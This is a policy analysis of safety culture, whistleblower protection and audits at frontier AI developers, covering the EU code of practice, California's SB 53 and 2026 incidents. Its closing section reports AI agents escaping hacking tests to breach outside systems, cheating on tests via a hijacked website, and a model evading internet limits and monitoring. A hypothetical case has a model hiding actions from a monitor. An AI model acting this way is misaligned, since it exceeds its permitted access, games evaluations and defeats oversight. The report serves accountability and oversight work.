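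Track records are harder to change. The institute advises its reviewers to weight evidence from the past two years twice as heavily as older cases, so a company that has reformed can improve its rating. A company can also benefit from keeping recent cases out of the news, for example by settling with a critic in return for silence. Meta's dispute with Wynn-Williams became public because she published her book anyway.

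### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, has campaigned since 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also supported the Future of Life Institute's research on policy quality, so the index and the campaign encourage similar changes. Published policies let job applicants compare employers and let outsiders check companies' survey answers.

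By June 2026 only two of the nine companies had published a full whistleblowing policy, first OpenAI and then Anthropic. Anthropic's policy is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers breaches of the company's own safety framework. Google and Meta describe some of their procedures in public codes of conduct. Meta told the institute it was working on a way for staff to report serious AI risks anonymously. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy but has not published it.

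Publication alone would not have exposed the problem at Meta, which lay in a contract and the company's decision to enforce it. The index's transparency scale has a higher level that requires figures such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how much employees trust the system. None of the nine companies has reached it, although the institute notes that Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish whistleblowing statistics every year. Small AI companies could combine several years or give ranges if they worry that such figures would identify the people involved. Even a rough count would show whether anyone uses the channel.

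## The European Union's code: seven indicators of risk culture

Public raters have to rely on what AI companies choose to publish. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand more information, and a company that misleads it risks a fine. A code of practice that accompanies the EU's rules lists seven indicators of a healthy "risk culture", which is roughly what other industries call safety culture, but no company has to meet any particular one.

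### A voluntary way to show compliance

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It places extra duties on the few whose models carry "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

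In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed these rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

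Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. It expects other companies to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may send them more requests for information. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, notes that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law.

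The European Commission lists 21 signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign any of it, claiming that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese developer is on the list.

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have signed the safety chapter. A signature is weak evidence of a good safety culture. Mistral and xAI signed and each got an F for governance in the index, while Meta refused to sign and got a D+.

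### The seven indicators

Under Measure 8.3 of the code, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people who manage systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. For each of the seven indicators, the table gives a record that would support it and an easy way to meet its wording.

| Indicator | Record that would support it | How a company could meet the words alone |
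|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | Minutes in which an executive accepts a costly delay for safety reasons | An email to all staff with the framework attached |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | A dated log of objections, with each reply and the name of the person who decided | A question session after the decision |
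| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Bonus terms, and safety testers' pay and promotions compared with other employees' | A safety bonus that everyone receives every year |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The full questionnaire, the response rate, and results by team over several years | One survey with gentle questions, just after a training session |
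| Staff actively use internal channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | Each report, what the company did about it, and how long that took | Counting routine queries as reports and closing them with a standard reply |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The notice and the policy | The yearly notice and a page on the staff website, which are all the words require |
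| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risk | Severance terms, and the later reviews, pay and departures of people who reported | Having no employee who dares to contact the authorities |

The code introduces the seven indicators as "examples of indicators" and joins the last two with "and/or", so a company could skip the staff survey and still claim to comply. The drafters probably intended this, because the code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, and a small change of wording would have made all seven compulsory. Every signatory is still bound by the general promise to promote a healthy culture, and a company that met none of the seven indicators would struggle to show that it had kept that promise.

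An outsider would have learned little about Boeing from some of the indicators. Calling safety the "top priority" sets a good tone from the top, but the small share of executives' bonuses that depended on safety was more useful evidence. Similarly, an AI developer that pays its testers a bonus for an on-time release gives them a reason to find nothing wrong, however often its chief executive talks about safety.

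The survey indicator has no pass mark, minimum response rate or standard questions. It also refers to "staff" in general, so a company-wide result could hide the answers that matter most. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 100 test models for dangerous capabilities. If 20 of the testers feel comfortable raising concerns and 95% of other staff do, the company can truthfully report 91%. Even if the company reported results for each team, the survey would measure climate, which has been only weakly related to accidents in other industries.

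The indicator on reporting channels is better because it covers both how much staff use the channels and how the company responds. The number of reports is ambiguous by itself, but if a company received 80 and changed something after 30 of them, its staff have some reason to keep reporting.

The wording on retaliation is narrow. It protects people who give information to "competent authorities", so it doesn't clearly cover someone who objects only inside the company. It probably wouldn't have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to members of OpenAI's board, whoever is right about why he lost his job. The text also mentions people "publishing" information, but it is unclear whether this covers statements to the public or only to authorities. If it covers public statements, OpenAI's policy on raising concerns doesn't meet the standard, because the policy doesn't generally protect such statements.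 One good feature is that the person needs only reasonable grounds for believing the information, so an employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake would still be protected.

### Responsibilities and resources

Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, is much more specific. The code presumes that a company complies if it has assigned all of the following responsibilities, as appropriate to the risks of its models:

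- A board committee or a similar independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- At least one executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the work on risk.
- A head of internal audit, or someone in an equivalent role, assures the board that the arrangements are adequate.

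Smaller companies can meet a lighter version. An assessor could check most of this from an organisation chart, committee charters and job descriptions. At Boeing, the same check would have exposed the gap in the board's committees, but not the fact that certification engineers still answered in practice to their old supervisors. An assessor should also ask who sets the monitoring executive's pay and whether that person has ever delayed a release.

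Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. The amounts only have to be "appropriate", which is open to interpretation, but an auditor could use budgets and computing logs to test a promise like the one OpenAI made to its superalignment team. A sharp fall in a safety team's share of computing power would deserve an explanation, although a company that doubled its total computing power could halve the share without giving the team any less.

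### What signatories put in their frameworks

A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework. The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk, but probably does not have to describe how the company promotes a healthy culture. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, seems to read the code this way in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), though the template includes a section on risk culture anyway.

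Of the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025, Anthropic's came closest to the code's indicators on reporting and retaliation, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's offered much less. xAI said it might survey its staff, but the survey would cover future developments in AI, not whether employees feel able to object.

The companies may do more than they have written down, but the Future of Life Institute's evidence includes no staff survey of the kind the code describes.

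### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can require documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

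Signatories must keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and produce this information on request. Whether this covers culture is debatable. METR interprets similar words elsewhere in the code as referring to the commitments on testing and safeguards, which would exclude Measure 8.3. But companies keep this information to show that they follow the whole chapter, so the AI Office has a good case for requesting survey results and reporting logs.

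Companies' answers to the AI Office should be more reliable than their answers to a public rater's questionnaire. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that each formal request must warn the company of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But the AI Office's main powers concern documents and models, so it would learn about employees mostly from what their employer sent, whereas the NRC's inspectors can interview nuclear plant workers directly.

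### Requests so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under the Act. Public accounts mention no question about risk culture, though one of the extra questions may have touched on it.

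In October 2026, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report.

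On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had corrected their practices (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). The question about practices comes closest to culture. A full answer would include whether anyone had warned of the fault beforehand and how managers had responded.

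Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A late report could therefore be due to poor monitoring or a wish to hide something. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she described investigations as a possible later step, which suggests the AI Office was still gathering information. By early December 2026, the office did not appear to have published a finding on any company's risk culture.

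Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If the Act is limited in this way, the AI Office may struggle to examine a company's culture before something goes wrong, because many of the most revealing decisions, such as whether to stop a test when an engineer objects, come before a model reaches customers.

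### The whistleblower channel and the Directive

Besides what companies send it, the AI Office can receive reports through a whistleblower tool from employees, contractors and other people with a professional connection to a model's developer. They can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Follow-up questions are valuable because a tip that says only "the test results were changed" gives an investigator little to work with. The general complaints tool cannot replace the whistleblower tool, because it requires users to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers.

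Legal protection comes mainly from the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states must put into national law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff can qualify. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

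The Directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm, such as a demotion, the employer has to show that it acted for another reason. The Directive can protect people who go public, but usually only after the authorities have failed to act or when the public is in imminent danger.

The code leaves all these obligations in place. So, despite the "and/or", an employer in Europe cannot treat the ban on retaliation as optional. The Directive also protects reports made inside a company, which the code's indicator does not clearly cover.

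However, the Directive protects only reports about breaches of law. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe would have to connect the danger to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. That is much easier than connecting it to securities law, as OpenAI's critics had to do in their complaint to the SEC. Geography is probably a bigger obstacle. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but is unlikely to get much help from a European court if an American employer then dismisses them.

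### Whether to make the indicators binding

Companies can currently choose which evidence of their culture to produce, and they have a reason to choose whatever flatters them. If every signatory had to ask its staff the same questions, the AI Office might find that 85% of testers at one developer felt free to object and only 40% at another. A company could not avoid an embarrassing result by skipping the survey. Binding rules would also help safety staff, who could tell a reluctant manager that the law requires a log of objections.

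But a fine for a low score would probably bias the survey. Many employees own shares in their company and would have a financial reason to answer generously, and managers might encourage them to. The AI Office would have to defend its pass mark in court. It would struggle to prove that a score of 60% is unhealthy, because little evidence links survey scores to safety. Signatories that disliked the new terms could leave the code, but they would then have to prove in another way that they comply with the Act.

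A better rule would make the records compulsory without setting a pass mark. Signatories would run a common survey, keep a dated log of concerns and replies, and give both to the AI Office. The office could fine companies for withholding or falsifying records, but would use poor results only to decide where to look more closely. The ban on retaliation should be fully binding, because it concerns what managers do and a regulator can prove a breach from documents and testimony. It should also cover people who object only inside the company.

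The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027. Signatories would then have to decide whether to sign any updated code.

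## United States: protected reporting channels and outside audits

The United States has no national counterpart to the European code's indicators, but California has a state law that covers internal warnings at AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors. This should produce records of reports and responses. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, although an earlier version did.

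### What employees can report, and to whom

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, have extra duties.

The law gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These incidents include model theft that leads to injury or property loss, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

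Covered employees can report that their company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, such as by ignoring its own published safety framework or making misleading statements about it. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This goes further than the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects only reports about breaches of law.

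However, the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently would not qualify, and neither would a huge cyberattack directed by a person. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

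Employees can take these reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, which is much the same standard as in the European code. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the protection of internal reports and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but criticised the choice of outside channels. It is unclear, for example, whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

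SB 53 does not protect statements to the public. Had it been in force, OpenAI could not have used its old exit agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but SB 53 alone would not have outlawed the agreement's ban on public criticism. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board might have qualified for protection if he could have connected weak security to one of the three kinds of catastrophe. The document he shared with three outside researchers would not have qualified, because the researchers were not on the law's list of recipients.

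### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It needs something like a secure two-way inbox to do this without learning the employee's name.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. Directors who receive employees' warnings every quarter could hardly claim in court that they did not know of them. In the second Boeing suit, by contrast, the shareholders had not even alleged that the board knew.

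The word "reasonable" gives companies wide discretion. A company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, whose duty is to the company, or an executive whom employees might want to report. The Institute for Law and AI also warns that a company could often work out who sent a report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying. If only 30 people can use the channel and four of them worked on a particular test, someone who reports a concern about its results has little anonymity.

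As of 26 January 2026, the institute counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough to need the channel. More companies have probably crossed both thresholds since, but outsiders may struggle to confirm this if a company does not publish how much computing power it used.

### Following one report

Suppose a tester at a large developer finds that a new model hid some of its actions from a monitoring system during ordinary internal use. The model is due for release in six weeks. Her manager leaves the finding out of the test summary, and on 11 January she reports this through the anonymous channel.

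By about 11 February, the company has to tell her how its investigation is going and what it has done about her report. By the end of March, its officers and directors should have seen both the report and the company's response. But the company releases the model in late February, before the directors see either. SB 53 does not require the company to delay a release while it investigates.

If the model's behaviour counts as a critical safety incident, the company must also report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. When the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If the summary is materially misleading, the tester can report that to the Attorney General as a breach of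 the law.

Her case could leave the following records.

| Record | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|
| The notice of her rights and her acknowledgement of it | Whether the company regarded her as a covered employee before any dispute. A company that puts up posters instead may have no such list |
| Her report | What she warned about, and how long before the release |
| The monthly updates | Whether the company took the actions it described, or sent the same sentence each time |
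| The quarterly papers for officers and directors | Whether they contain her warning or a milder version of it |
| Any report to the Office of Emergency Services | Whether the stated date of discovery matches the date of her report |
| The published risk summary | Whether the results match what she found |
| Her appraisals, pay and assignments | Whether they changed after the company learned or guessed who she was |

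The records are most useful when compared with each other. If an employee wrote that the model "hid its actions from the monitor" and the directors' papers mention a "minor logging anomaly", someone softened the warning before it reached the directors. A regulator could establish that without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

The records may be difficult to obtain. SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping the reports and updates, although companies must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. It also gives no agency a right to inspect the channel routinely, so the Attorney General would probably have to open an investigation or bring a case to obtain the records.

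### What the public will see

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of reports from covered employees each year. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state can share them with the legislature, the federal government and other agencies.

Confidentiality protects the people who report, but an investor comparing companies will learn almost nothing from the summaries. If the Attorney General reviewed 12 reports in a year, all 12 could have come from one developer. The total also excludes reports that stay in a company's internal channel. The state could make the summaries more useful by adding how many reports led to an investigation and how many of the people who reported had first tried the company's own channel.

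### Who falls outside the law

It is unclear how many employees count as "covered". The Institute for Law and AI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but they have no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A product engineer who finds a dangerous result therefore has weaker protection than a safety tester.

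SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. It also does not protect outside organisations that evaluate models. Its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees, so someone who resigns and then reports a danger cannot be sure of protection. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

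The California Legislature deliberately left contractors out. An Assembly analysis of the final changes lists their removal alongside a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Remedies in court

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the action the company took against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This makes it risky for a manager to rely on a sudden poor appraisal to justify the action. But an employee who reported anonymously may have trouble with the first step, because she has to show that the company knew or suspected she made the report.

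Employees who are prepared to sue have strong protections. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals. An employee who wins may also recover her lawyers' fees.

The law lets employees use the reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, and have no claim under SB 53.

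The state's penalties for retaliation are much weaker. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the maximum is $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A large developer that ignores its own safety framework risks up to $1 million per violation. An investor is more likely to notice a lawsuit than either penalty, since a lawsuit can make internal messages public.

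### A federal bill without a vote

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect current and former employees as well as independent contractors nationwide.

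Under the bill, people could report violations of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal the technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial danger. The bill sets no 50-casualty threshold. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, people could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double their lost pay.

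The bill had made no progress by June 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. Unanimous consent is quick, but a single senator can block it by objecting, as happened to several other bills the week Grassley tried (KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026)). Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

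Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on the safety of the most advanced models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Whistleblower protection has a better chance of passing than most AI proposals because it has sponsors from both parties, though it has not yet had a vote.

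### What the audit laws would examine

California came close to requiring outside audits in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the bill's history from the governor's veto of a stricter bill in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to get an annual audit, starting in 2030 to give the new profession time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Developers now only have to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and report how far outside evaluators were involved before each release, though a company could comply by writing that it used none.

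The audits would have checked whether developers complied "with their own safety protocols", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it. An auditor can ask for minutes to check a promise that the board will review dangerous results before a release, but has no way to test a promise that the company "may consider" a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found such wording in most companies' frameworks and noted that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, so an outside auditor might have little earlier work to build on at those companies.

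A compliance audit can still cover safety culture if the company's framework contains promises about it. If a company promises not to retaliate, the auditor has a reason to examine what happened to people who objected. But the company can also delete the promise, which would make the next audit easier to pass. SB 53 would require it to publish the new framework within 30 days and justify the change, which might embarrass it.

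Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about culture will depend on whether auditors can interview staff and read records of staff concerns, or can only compare the company's conduct with its framework. Two California bills from 2025 deal more with who does the checking. An early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. These bodies could include culture in their standards, but they would also have a reason to keep the standards easy enough to attract applicants. AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could help exclude bad auditors, but the bill does not require auditors to examine culture.

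Congress may replace the state rules. In June 2026, two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft that would require the largest developers to have two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft also included whistleblower protections (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*). The sponsors later split it into separate bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require review by "independent verification organizations" and bring the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

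A federal law that replaced the anonymous channel with two audits a year would leave employees worse off if the auditors never spoke to staff. SB 53 is also under pressure from the White House, which in December 2025 ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws on AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### An audit of the whole company

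In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go beyond compliance. Auditors would check a company's claims, compare its practices with regulations and the industry's best practice, and examine how it makes decisions about safety. They would choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, so that a developer could not pass by promising very little.

How much auditors can learn about a company's culture depends on the level of assurance. At the first of the proposal's four levels, they can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Investors should not treat even a favourable first-level report as a judgement on the company's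 culture.

The proposal treats safety culture as slow to change. Auditors would assess it periodically and in depth, with extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release, and use automated checks for things that change from day to day. This fits the distinction between culture and climate. However, a good result could be out of date well before the next full assessment, for instance if half the safety team resigned, so the auditors would have to state the conditions under which their conclusions remained valid.

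Auditors could use an existing scale from safety research. The sociologist Ron Westrum developed it to describe how organisations handle unwelcome information, and it runs from "pathological" through "bureaucratic" to "generative". In a pathological organisation, managers punish people who bring such information. In a bureaucratic one, managers tend to neglect them, and procedure holds up their warnings. In a generative one, managers encourage people to bring bad news, and then act on it.

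The tester's case could end in any of these ways. Her manager might try to find out who sent the report. The staff who run the channel might write "under review" every month until the model is on sale. Or the company might repeat the test before the release and tell the other testers what it found. The scale works well here because it describes how the company behaves, but two auditors might disagree about whether a slow reply shows bureaucracy or careful investigation. Auditors should therefore publish the facts behind the label, such as how many warnings they followed and how many led to a change.

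To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one already does for firms that audit the accounts of American public companies. Boards and some regulators would get the full audit report, while the public might get a redacted version.

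Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or insure AI risks, and these could gain business if audits became compulsory. The authors' experience is useful, but their employers' financial interest is a reason to include people from outside the field on the body that sets the standards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies made voluntary commitments to outside evaluation before any federal law required it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Earlier that year, Amodei had called for compulsory third-party testing of models. An embedded evaluator could learn more about culture than a tester who only receives a finished model, because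 much of what matters happens in the meetings before a release.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has set up the committee, but Boeing's experience suggests that having one is a poor indicator of whether employees trust the company. The auditor could be more useful if the job includes examining how the company handles warnings.

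There is a strong case for putting evaluators inside a company. Like resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, they could be present when an engineer objected and see who responded. They could also compare what managers said in a meeting with what the company published a week later. An auditor who arrives six months afterwards has to rely on meeting minutes and what people remember.

But evaluators who work beside the same people every day may come to share their assumptions, and some may hope for a job at the company. They also depend on the company for access because, unlike Little Harbor at Millstone, they have no regulator's order behind them. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators, so one who took a warning to the Attorney General could lose that access with no remedy under the law.

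The right to publish matters as much as access. If evaluators need the company's permission to speak, their silence is as hard to interpret as that of OpenAI's former employees before 2024. A sensible contract would let the company correct factual errors and remove real secrets, but not block or delay the conclusions. Evaluators should publish on fixed dates, whether or not they have found a problem, and list what the company refused to show them.

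Auditors' dependence on client fees creates a similar problem. Suppose an auditor has five AI developers as clients and each pays $4 million a year. One harsh report could cost it a fifth of its income, and more if it scared off other clients. Large accounting firms can spread this risk over thousands of clients, but there are too few leading AI developers for their auditors to do the same. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to fees paid by the audited company, but changing who chooses the auditor is easier than finding someone else to pay.

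Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could appoint the auditors and set their terms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded by the firms it regulates, is a precedent. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a similar body in July 2026 to check the safety of AI models. The industry could still press such a body to be lenient with all developers, but no single developer could dismiss an auditor for criticising it.

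## The 2026 incidents: what disclosure, pauses and resignations reveal

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems without permission. The incidents gave outsiders evidence of how the two companies behave when something goes wrong. In the same months, OpenAI paused training, shelved a model and dismissed three safety researchers, and several employees resigned with public criticism.

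### What the agents did

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data sets. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the site's servers between 11 and 13 July to get information they needed for their task. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

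Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI agents had taken over a communally edited German website earlier in the year and used it to cheat in tests, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports that OpenAI's models also hacked Australian government websites, which led the company to review its agents' activities more broadly. The Associated Press reported in September that agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

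On 20 September, an OpenAI model still in training got around the limits on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic hacking incident in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* also mentions security incidents involving Google's models but gives no details. It mentions no incidents involving Meta's models, but that does not prove that none occurred.

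### How long disclosure took

The time between an incident and its discovery mostly shows how well a company monitors its agents, while the time between discovery and disclosure shows how willing the company is to admit a problem. An assessor needs both intervals, but for most of these incidents at least one date is missing.

| Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Did disclosure follow outside reporting? |
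|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, 7 days after the attack ended | Unknown. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion | By OpenAI in late July, at most 11 days after discovery | Yes. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| OpenAI: German website, earlier in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Early September | Yes. Reuters revealed it |
| OpenAI: Australian government websites, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
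| OpenAI: US government sites, summer | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: model in training, 20 September | Unknown, though a monitor alerted staff | Unknown | By 25 September, at most 5 days after the event | No earlier outside report known |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the first breach if that was in April | No. Press coverage began the next day |
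| Google: details unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta: no incident identified | – | – | – | – |

The table does not establish that OpenAI discloses incidents faster than Anthropic, because Anthropic's three to four months are counted from the earliest possible breach, and it may have discovered the breaches only in July. If so, its monitoring was poor but it was fairly open about what it found. If it had known since May, the same delay would be much worse. Anthropic disclosed its breaches two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, so the attack on Hugging Face may have prompted it to check its own tests.

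Hugging Face noticed the break-in and told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, but much weaker evidence of secrecy, since OpenAI could not disclose its agents' involvement before discovering it.

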